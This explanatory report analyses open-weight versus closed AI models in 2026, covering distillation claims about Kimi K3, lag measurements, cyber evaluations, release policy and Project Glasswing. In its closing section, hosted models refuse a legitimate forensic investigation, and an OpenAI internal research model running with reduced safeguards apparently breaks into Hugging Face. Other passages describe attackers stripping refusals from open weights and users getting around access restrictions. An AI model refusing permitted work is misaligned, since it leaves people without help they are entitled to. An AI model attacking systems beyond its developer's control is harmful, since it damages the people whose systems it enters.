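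Moonshot had already responded to the rumours of distillation that had circulated since the launch. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, said that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's design and that it was not a distilled copy, as 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. Moonshot puts the efficiency gain over K2 at about 2.5 times. That gain alone would narrow a tenfold compute gap to a fourfold one, but only if the leaders had made no gains of their own in the meantime. Huang also said that the new training method achieves with 20 trillion tokens what would otherwise take 40 trillion, according to 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*.

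The best public evidence for some distillation is that K3 sometimes introduces itself as Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it did so in a significant share of answers. Lambert explains that a model trained to reproduce another's text picks up phrases that appear often in it. K3's training data therefore very likely included text from Claude. This evidence doesn't show which version of Claude the text came from, how Moonshot got it, or how much K3 learned from it.

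The specific claim about Fable looks weaker, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3, when most of the work on a model of K3's size must have been finished. Lambert thinks distillation from Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers also objected that the US had offered no evidence. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, attacked K3 because he thinks open-weight models reduce the returns on frontier research, but even he conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

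K3 therefore seems to be mainly the work of a capable team with a lot of compute. Claude's outputs seem to have helped too, but nobody outside Moonshot can measure how much. Moonshot used most of the methods available to a developer trying to catch up, and by publishing the weights and tools, it made several of those methods easier for the next developer to use.

### The cost of staying at the frontier

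Leading developers rarely disclose what a training run costs. Outside estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 include $130 million, which Korinek and Vipra cite, and $192 million. If spending kept growing 3.1-fold a year, a comparable frontier run in 2026 would cost roughly $4 billion to $6 billion. This is an extrapolation, but total spending has grown at least as fast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 23 times the total for all of 2023.

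Because training is largely a one-off expense, its cost per customer falls as a developer gains customers. A $4 billion training run costs $40 per customer for a company with 100 million customers and $4,000 for one with a million.

The same logic limits how many developers can survive. As an invented example, suppose the whole market can cover $40 billion a year in training costs. That supports at most ten developers if each needs $4 billion a year, but only three if each needs $12 billion. If the market also triples, it can still support ten. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether training costs or expected profits will grow faster. They also point to a newer advantage for leading developers, who can use their better models to build the next ones sooner.

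Korinek and Vipra believe rising costs played an important part in three deals in 2024. Microsoft hired the founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.AI. None of the three start-ups has competed at the frontier since. Developers of open models are also under pressure. Users try only the most successful open models, and Lambert expects many small and mid-sized developers to retreat into niches or change their business.

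New companies can still enter the field with rich backers. Moonshot is only three years old, but Alibaba and Tencent had both invested in it by 2024. Its success shows that a company can start late and succeed, but provides much less evidence about whether one can do so with little funding.

### Whether racing widens the field

Competition to release models probably lets more developers build models somewhat behind the frontier. Within two years of GPT-3, when nobody was competing for a mass audience, about ten developers had trained a comparable model. Within twenty months of GPT-4, sixteen had surpassed it, although it had cost far more to train. Better chips and methods explain some of the difference. But competition also attracted investment, created a market in training tasks that followers can buy second-hand, and put strong models on sale for anyone to study.

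Racing has more likely reduced the number of developers at the frontier than increased it. It raises the price of compute and staff, and it ended the open publication that helped followers before ChatGPT. In February 2026 Lambert counted only four substantial providers of closed models, while the market for open models was far more crowded. K3 is the best reason to doubt that the leading group is permanently closed, since Moonshot, an independent company, came close to it with much less money. To stay close, Moonshot would have to increase its spending about as fast as the leaders do. Cheaper training won't change that, because the leaders' training gets cheaper too.

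## How far behind the leaders are freely available models?

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier on one index of general ability. Other measurements made since 2025 range from about two to ten months. Much of that spread comes from choices about which tests to use, which models to include and what counts as catching up.

### How to compute a lag

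The usual method has three steps:

1. Pick a test, or an index that combines many tests, and collect the scores of closed and open-weight models.
2. Note the day an open-weight model's weights became public.
3. Look back to the first day on which a closed model had an equal or higher score. The lag is the number of days in between.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to major releases from May 2024 to December 2026. It used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose Progress Index puts older and newer models on one scale. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

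| Open-weight model | Weights published | Closed model that got there first | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 27 July 2026 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | 64 days |
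| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 175 days |

The lags come from Raschka, but the closed models in the first three rows are inferred from the dates. Ergo was the strongest American open-weight model when it came out, but K3.1 Pro was stronger, so counting only American open-weight models roughly doubles the current lag.

The lag also depends on which end date is used. Customers could use Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service 11 days before the weights came out, and counting to that day gives a lag of 84 days instead of 95. After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December. An average over all days is therefore higher than an average over release days. If a new open-weight leader appeared every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release,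 the lag would rise from 64 to 154 days between releases and average about 109.

### Measurements of general ability

Epoch AI has measured the average lag twice with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests). In October 2025, it compared the record scores of closed and open-weight models over time and measured how much later open-weight models reached each score. Since January 2023, the lag had averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which Epoch reported as about three months.

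For the second study, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. This is only weak evidence that open-weight models had fallen further behind, because four months is well within the earlier interval and Epoch had changed its method.

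Both studies counted near-ties as catching up. In the 2026 study, an open-weight model had to outscore the closed one in only 5% of the simulated samples that Epoch drew from the benchmark data. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Counting near-ties also affects the lag for Llama 3.1 405B, which is 71 days in Raschka's data but zero in the 2025 study, because that study rated the model level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the closed leader at the time.

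A separate 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks set score thresholds, mostly five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model crossed each one. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on the eight with private ones. These figures are based on about 110 crossings. Many models had not been tested on every benchmark, so the analysis also relied on judgements about whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and people overruled some of them.

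Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models lag the leaders by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that scores models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch's.

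### Measurements of cyber skills

AISI's July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is based on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks that each need a particular skill, such as reverse engineering, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

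Two other groups got similar results. Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, The Decoder reported. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored at the level the closed frontier had reached on Epoch AI's cyber index six to seven months earlier. When Epoch AI first built the index, it combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. AISI's tests cover a different mix of skills, so these figures don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

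Anthropic puts the gap at about five months. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and the two models may not be equally good at building exploits even if both can do it.

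The size of the gap depends heavily on how well a model must perform to count as having caught up. In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing bodies tried Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. By the easiest standard, completing the attack at least once, K3 was about three months behind Mythos Preview, the first model to do so. But K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts and on average reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The agencies also gave the models 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never met the hardest standard, running arbitrary code, whereas the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

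These lags all measure how long ago the leading models reached the level that open-weight models have reached now. They don't show when open-weight models will reach today's frontier. In December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The lag for that ability can be measured only once an open-weight model also solves the network.

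### Why studies disagree about the trend

In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports nearly the opposite. Its estimate of the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3, released less than four weeks before R1, and fell to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026.

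R1 was much better than V3 at reasoning, so the lag could really have dropped within a month. But a real drop would not explain why one analysis shows the lag growing after January 2025 and the other shows a small lag.

Much of the 9.8-month lag comes from the choice of index. yaroslavvb scored every model on the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index current in June 2026, which uses tests hard enough for 2026 models. Older models do badly on nearly all of these tests, so small chance differences determine how they rank against each other. On this index, the first closed model to match V3 was Claude 3 Opus, released in early March 2024. On Epoch's index, as of October 2025, V3 scored 132.3 and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.8. The first closed models to reach V3's level on that index were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, which makes the lag three and a half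 months.

V3 also looks better on tests from its own time. When Cloutier and colleagues combined four benchmarks from each period, V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o, first released seven and a half months earlier, scored 95.5. None of these indexes is simply wrong, but tests that could distinguish between 2024 models are a better guide to a model from that year, so the 9.8-month peak is probably exaggerated.

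A developer can also train its model, deliberately or not, on questions like those in well-known benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its general ability. If followers do this more than leaders, public tests will understate the lag, which would explain why the lag is about twice as long on private tests. Epoch also thinks its four-month figure may be too low for this reason.

But private tests are also biased, in a way that makes the lag look longer. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosts, and a host that sets a model up badly will lower its score. Developers of closed models have also had some access to two of the private test families, which would make their models look better than they are. The true lag on unfamiliar tasks is therefore probably longer than the 4 to 6 months measured on public tests, but it could well be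 shorter than the 8 to 10 months measured on private ones.

No single figure fits all skills. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 ranked ahead of every closed model for work on the visible part of websites, but answered only about 39% of the hardest problems on a mathematics test where some closed models get close to 90%. K3's measured lag would therefore be shorter on an index with more web design and longer on one with more mathematics. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert suggests that closed developers may come to dominate in an area where they can train directly on feedback from their users, which few benchmarks would capture.

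Public release dates can understate the lag, because laboratories may have stronger models that they have not released. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model, caught up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, so the actual gap was closer to 21 months, nearly as long as the 23 months between GPT-3's publication and Meta's copy. Followers also hold finished models before publishing them, but usually for less than seven months.

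These problems make the lag hard to forecast. In *Prediction*, Dborin plotted the same kind of look-back lag and predicted that a frontier open model would come out on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured the lag on that day and found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

Mozilla's estimates would support another optimistic forecast, that open-weight models will catch up with closed ones in about 11 months. This assumes a starting lag of 4.4 months and uses Mozilla's calculation that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. But METR itself puts the doubling time for AI on software tasks at about 4.2 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). If closed models improve at that pace, open-weight models would need nearly five years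 to catch up. Neither forecast deserves much trust, because changing one uncertain estimate by 1.3 months accounts for the whole difference between them.

### Having the weights and being able to run them

A three-month lag measures the time until people can download a model, but most of them don't have the hardware to run it. Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.56 terabytes, more than four times as much as GPT-3's. Mozilla recommends running K3 on 64 or more AI chips. Running it with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines to serve many people at once.

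Smaller open-weight models are easier to run but further behind. In Mozilla's data, which went up to 1 September 2026, the best open-weight model of any size was three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index. The best one that fits on one server scored 52.6, ten points below the top, and the best for a single chip scored 40, 23 points below. Tom's Hardware points out that Mozilla's four-month lag compares models running on hosted services, so it doesn't apply to someone running a model on one server.

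Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier's performance within a year or less, according to its *Open-weight models*. However, even a small model can need professional equipment. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small fits on a single Nvidia B300, a professional chip, and takes up at least 180 gigabytes of its memory.

The lag therefore depends on what hardware the user has. A company or government with its own data centre can run a near-frontier model privately within about three to six months. A person with a good home computer waits up to a year. Anyone else can pay an outside host to run K3, which gives more independence than a closed model but less than owning the hardware, since the host can still cut a customer off. So publishing the weights of very large models increases the number of organisations that hold a frontier-like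 model much more than the number of individuals who do.

### What a steady lag says about racing

If competition speeds up leaders and followers equally, the lag stays the same even though capabilities reach the public sooner. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months. The table assumes that each doubling time stays constant and that open-weight models are always four months behind.

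| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models handle tasks eight times as long | Month 24 | Month 14 |
| Open-weight models handle them | Month 28 | Month 18 |
| Lag | 4 months | 4 months |
| Task length open-weight models manage, compared with closed ones | 71% | 55% |

At the faster pace, anyone can download the same capability ten months sooner, though the lag doesn't show this. The faster pace also leaves open-weight models further behind in ability at any given moment. thezvi made this point about K3 in *On Kimi K3*, writing that "the months are denser now." He judged K3 to be at least four and probably six months behind, which he said was fewer months than for earlier open models.

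Progress at the frontier seems to have sped up. On Epoch's index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 158 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a gain of about eight points in eight and a half months. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, a further gain of about 16 points in less than seven months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch revises its scores as new results come in, so the exact sizes of these gains are unreliable, but the direction is clear. Raschka put the lags for Moonshot's two models that year at 95 and 64 days, and Moonshot could only have stayed that close by speeding up as well.

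That is a considerable achievement for a company with much less compute. Cheaper training alone would not have kept followers this close while the leaders' budgets grew. The followers must also have raised their spending, improved their efficiency faster than the leaders did, or gained a great deal from the leaders' work. Competition could have encouraged any of these.

### Why the lag doesn't isolate the effect of competition

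The studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, and none was designed to measure the effects of competition. Both kinds of model come from the same competitive industry, so nobody knows how large the lag would have been without competition.

Even the direction of the effect is unclear, because a leader can lengthen the lag by racing to release a model and shorten it by holding one back out of caution. Suppose a rival's success leads OpenAI to release a model 20 days early, as some insiders said of GPT-5.2, and a follower matches it on the same day it would have anyway. The lag is now 20 days longer, though the follower is no slower and the public got the capability sooner. If OpenAI instead holds its model back for 20 days, the lag shrinks by 20 days and nobody gains anything.

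The lag also depends on what followers choose to publish. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark but did not publish its weights. Epoch gave it a score of 155.1, almost level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. Less than two weeks later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months before. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights at launch, the lag that month would have been about two months instead of five, with no change in Meta's ability to build models. Both figures are rough, because Epoch's margins of error are several points wide. Competition also influences decisions like Meta's, and can push companies either to publish their weights or to withhold them.

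Comparing skills might eventually separate some of these causes. Epoch tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a skill that no company is competing over, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. Developers compete hardest over programming. On Terminal-Bench, a test of programming and similar work, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 in Mozilla's data, and Opus was only about two months older. The smaller gap could mean that competition helps followers catch up, but followers also have far more public code to learn from than photographs of half-built furniture, and they can train for Terminal-Bench because it is public.

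## Who gains when a model spreads, and does withholding it help?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, hospitals, security firms, criminals and foreign armies can all download them on the same day. Publication makes the biggest difference to people who could not otherwise get a comparable model, so the case for publishing depends largely on who those people are and what they do with the model.

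American companies argued about this in public in July 2026. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, and US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models.

### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter defending open-weight models. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices. They say customers keep control of their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also say competition extends to chips, cloud services and applications, which spreads the gains from AI more widely.

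The signatories' claims about security are more contested. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that many outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they are free to examine. They add that closed models are not inherently safe, because intruders can breach a provider, and if everyone relies on a few providers, each one is a single point of failure.

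The letter draws on the history of open-source software, but the comparison has limits. A programmer who finds a flaw in published code can write a correction, and every user who updates gets it. Nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read code, so outsiders mostly have to find its faults by experiment. A criminal can also keep using the old weights after a corrected version is released.

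Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that he agreed with much of it and that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

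Amodei rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a dangerous virus into a weapon, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. Software makers can often correct a flaw within days, so evidence from cyberattacks can't settle whether broad access favours defenders in biology. Amodei wants compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release, but he concedes that the tests would have to be global to work.

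He also thinks open weights have little to do with the concentration of power he fears most. An authoritarian state could train the most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. Publishing other models would do little about that, though it could still limit the power of private companies, which was the signatories' concern.

Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that safety scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies benefit from rules that keep competitors out. On the other side, Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. A company's signature is also weak evidence of what it believes. The Axios article, published on 22 July, put OpenAI on Anthropic's side, but within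 days OpenAI had signed the letter, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

### Recall, safeguards and the number of holders

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw the model, which offers protection if it is dangerous. The British accountancy body ICAEW reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. But most of the customers who lost access had done nothing wrong, and anyone running their own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it.

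In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) writes that a malicious actor who has a model's weights can switch off outside filters, train the model to stop refusing, or add harmful abilities, all without anyone watching. Some models need little alteration. TechInformed reports that when British and American government testers evaluated Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks. Safeguards that a skilled attacker can remove may still deter a casual one, so they can be worth including if they don't obstruct legitimate users too often.

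Each additional holder also adds a chance that something will go wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each holder independently has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in a given year. The chance of at least one incident that year is then about 10% with 10 holders and 63% with 100. In reality, most holders would never attack anyone, and some would use the model to stop attacks. Having few holders is also risky, because a fault or theft at one large provider can affect all its customers at once.

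### Marginal risk

Supporters of open release often reply that only a model's marginal risk should count, since people may already have a substitute. For example, around the time it released gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested the larger of the two models on practical biological knowledge that someone could misuse. Zhang reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. But open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so much of this knowledge was already available to download. According to Zhang, OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the release could add new capabilities in this area.

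Small increases in risk can add up. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the total risk rises by 63%, though every developer can truthfully say its own model added little. Followers benefit most from this argument because they can always point to an earlier model. As more developers compete, one of them will be able to make the argument more often.

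The answer also depends on the baseline. A closed model may be as capable as an open-weight one but less useful to an attacker, because its developer can refuse requests and ban users. Zhang notes that a common baseline is often hard to establish.

### Commey's model of withholding

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats marginal risk as a matter of time. If a developer withholds a model that is useful for both attack and defence, each group has to wait until it can get an adequate substitute. There are three groups:

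- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals. They can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model.
- Defenders, meaning the many organisations and software maintainers that protect computer systems. They often lack the money for such routes, or can't legally use them.
- Opportunistic attackers, who have few resources and act only when access is easy.

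Commey assumes that a group still without a substitute has the same chance of finding one in the next week, however long it has already waited. The chance of having a substitute by time t is then 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the group's acquisition rate, and the average wait is 1/λ. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, λ is the sum of their rates. In Commey's baseline, the rate is 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43 years.

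Withholding a model gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders whenever the adversaries acquire it at a higher rate. Commey measures the difference by giving later access less weight, with a discount rate ρ of 0.35 per year. A group's expected discounted time with the capability is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), where λ is its acquisition rate. At the baseline rates, this is 2.09 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, compared with 2.86 for a group that has the model from the start.

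Commey also asks how much immediate release would add by a given date. Release raises everyone's chance of having the capability to 100%, so it adds e^(−λt) of the model's full usefulness to a group. After one year at the baseline rates, the results are:

| Group | Acquisition rate per year | Chance of a substitute within a year | Share of the full uplift that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
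| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Nearly 100% |

Defenders gain more from release than sophisticated adversaries do, because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. This assumes that the model is equally useful to both groups. If it is more than 1.28 times as useful to adversaries, they gain more. Adversaries also gain more if defenders find substitutes faster than they do. If the rates are 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 82% of the uplift adversaries get from the model and 22% of the uplift defenders get.

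None of this shows that release is better. Opportunistic attackers gain the most in the example, and even modest harm from each could outweigh the defenders' entire gain. Release also can't be undone, which Commey counts as a separate drawback. But a state that already has an equally capable model loses nothing when a developer withholds another, while defenders may lose a useful tool.

### Four ways to release a model

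Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. At the baseline values, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years. Immediate release of open weights with safeguards is a close second, controlled access is third, and open weights with almost no safeguards are last.

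Commey chose these values for illustration, so the ranking is not a recommendation. Commey tested how much the ranking depends on the values by trying 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards ranked first in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal safeguards in 6.8%. When Commey widened the range of each input, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right.

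Controlled access won in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% of cases in the highest quarter. It did best when misuse was severe and sophisticated adversaries were slow to find substitutes.

The model rests on simplifying assumptions: a group either has an adequate substitute or has none, the developer keeps to its announced policy, and the selected defenders never leak the AI model. Nobody has measured the acquisition rates, how many attackers public release would newly enable, or how long defenders take to turn access into protection.

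The example assumes that the three groups find substitutes independently, and of its assumptions this one fits the present market worst. When another developer publishes comparable weights, all three groups can download them that day. If that happens within five months, a developer that withholds its own model for a year delays opportunistic attackers by at most five months. Their acquisition rate is then far from zero, so release adds less to their abilities than the example suggests. Competition produces more substitutes, which reduces both the harm from one more release and the protection that withholding offers.

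Commey warns that a developer's own interests are a poor guide to which policy is best for society. A company that earns money from controlled access may withhold too much, and one that gains customers from free models may publish too much.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, then released larger ones in stages. By Commey's count, it released the largest weights 264 days after the announcement. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, trained their own copy of the largest model and published it in August 2019, before OpenAI released its own. The staged release therefore kept such a model from the public for about six months rather than nine.

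GPT-2 is weak evidence about the value of withholding models. It wrote passable text but had nothing like the abilities of models that attack computer systems, so defenders had little to repair while it was withheld.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos are a better test, because the company withheld a specific dangerous ability and gave defenders something to do with the time. On 7 April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, and were to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison judged the restriction necessary, since similar abilities would soon spread and the software industry needed time to prepare. (Willison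 (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, wrote this on the day of the announcement.)

By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later the company released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, the public version, passed risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 remained restricted, according to the personal website mythos.one. In October Anthropic opened its most capable models to qualifying security professionals through three tiers of access, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

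Unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos by late April, according to the AI Engineering Weekly Digest (2026), which cites TechCrunch. If so, some people got around the restriction within three weeks. A developer can revoke such access, which it could not do if the weights had leaked.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI counts the two models' gains in cyber ability among the largest it has observed. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model, like Mythos Preview.

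The first downloadable model to partially match Mythos Preview was Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July, 111 days after the Mythos announcement. Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts and reached step 22 on average, according to daily.dev's summary. K3 completed it once and averaged five fewer steps. Anthropic's own estimate of the gap for GLM-5.3 was about five months, so withholding Mythos seems to have kept similar capabilities from being downloadable for roughly four to five months.

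Whether that was long enough depends on how quickly the partners could use what they found. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender with early access finishes in time, meaning before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public:

chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the adversaries' acquisition rate, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's baseline μ of 2.5 means a defender takes 4.8 months on average. With a head start of five months and λ at 0.95, the chance is about 55%. If adversaries cannot get a substitute during those months, it rises to 65%. But with slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and quick adversaries (λ = 4), a one-year head start gives only an 11% chance.

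These show why finding 10,000 flaws does not mean they have been fixed, although they are not estimates for Glasswing. A fix protects nobody until someone has tested it and users have installed it. Each stronger model also requires a new head start. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were far better than Mythos Preview at finding ways into a network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

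### Attacks with cheap open models

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency partly attributed the attackers' lower costs to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers combine these models with software that security professionals designed to test their own defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that one security company has found 10,848 services running such software, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

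The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new abilities, but they had become faster and more persistent, and could attack more targets at lower cost. A review of marginal risk that covered only new kinds of attack enabled by an open-weight model would have missed these changes. In July, AISI estimated, in figures Commey cites, that a long simulated attack at advertised prices cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the models are not equally capable.

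It is unclear how much of the rise would have happened without open-weight models. The NCSC names both open-weight models and resellers of closed models as sources, but does not say how many attacks used each. The rise began around when open-weight models approached Mythos Preview's abilities, but attacks on old weaknesses did not need a model that strong.

David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. Zhang gives a similar reason: an attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to guard every route and can't fully trust AI tools in important systems. This is evidence against the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders, at least for now. But the NCSC says the attacks are easy to detect, and that standard security practice would prevent nearly all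 of them.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

In July 2026 Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in to its systems, which meant analysing more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Its staff first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable.

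The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own hardware. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems. Hugging Face did not know at the time what had attacked it, but OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to an internal research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards. A model withheld from the public can still cause harm if its developer loses control of it.

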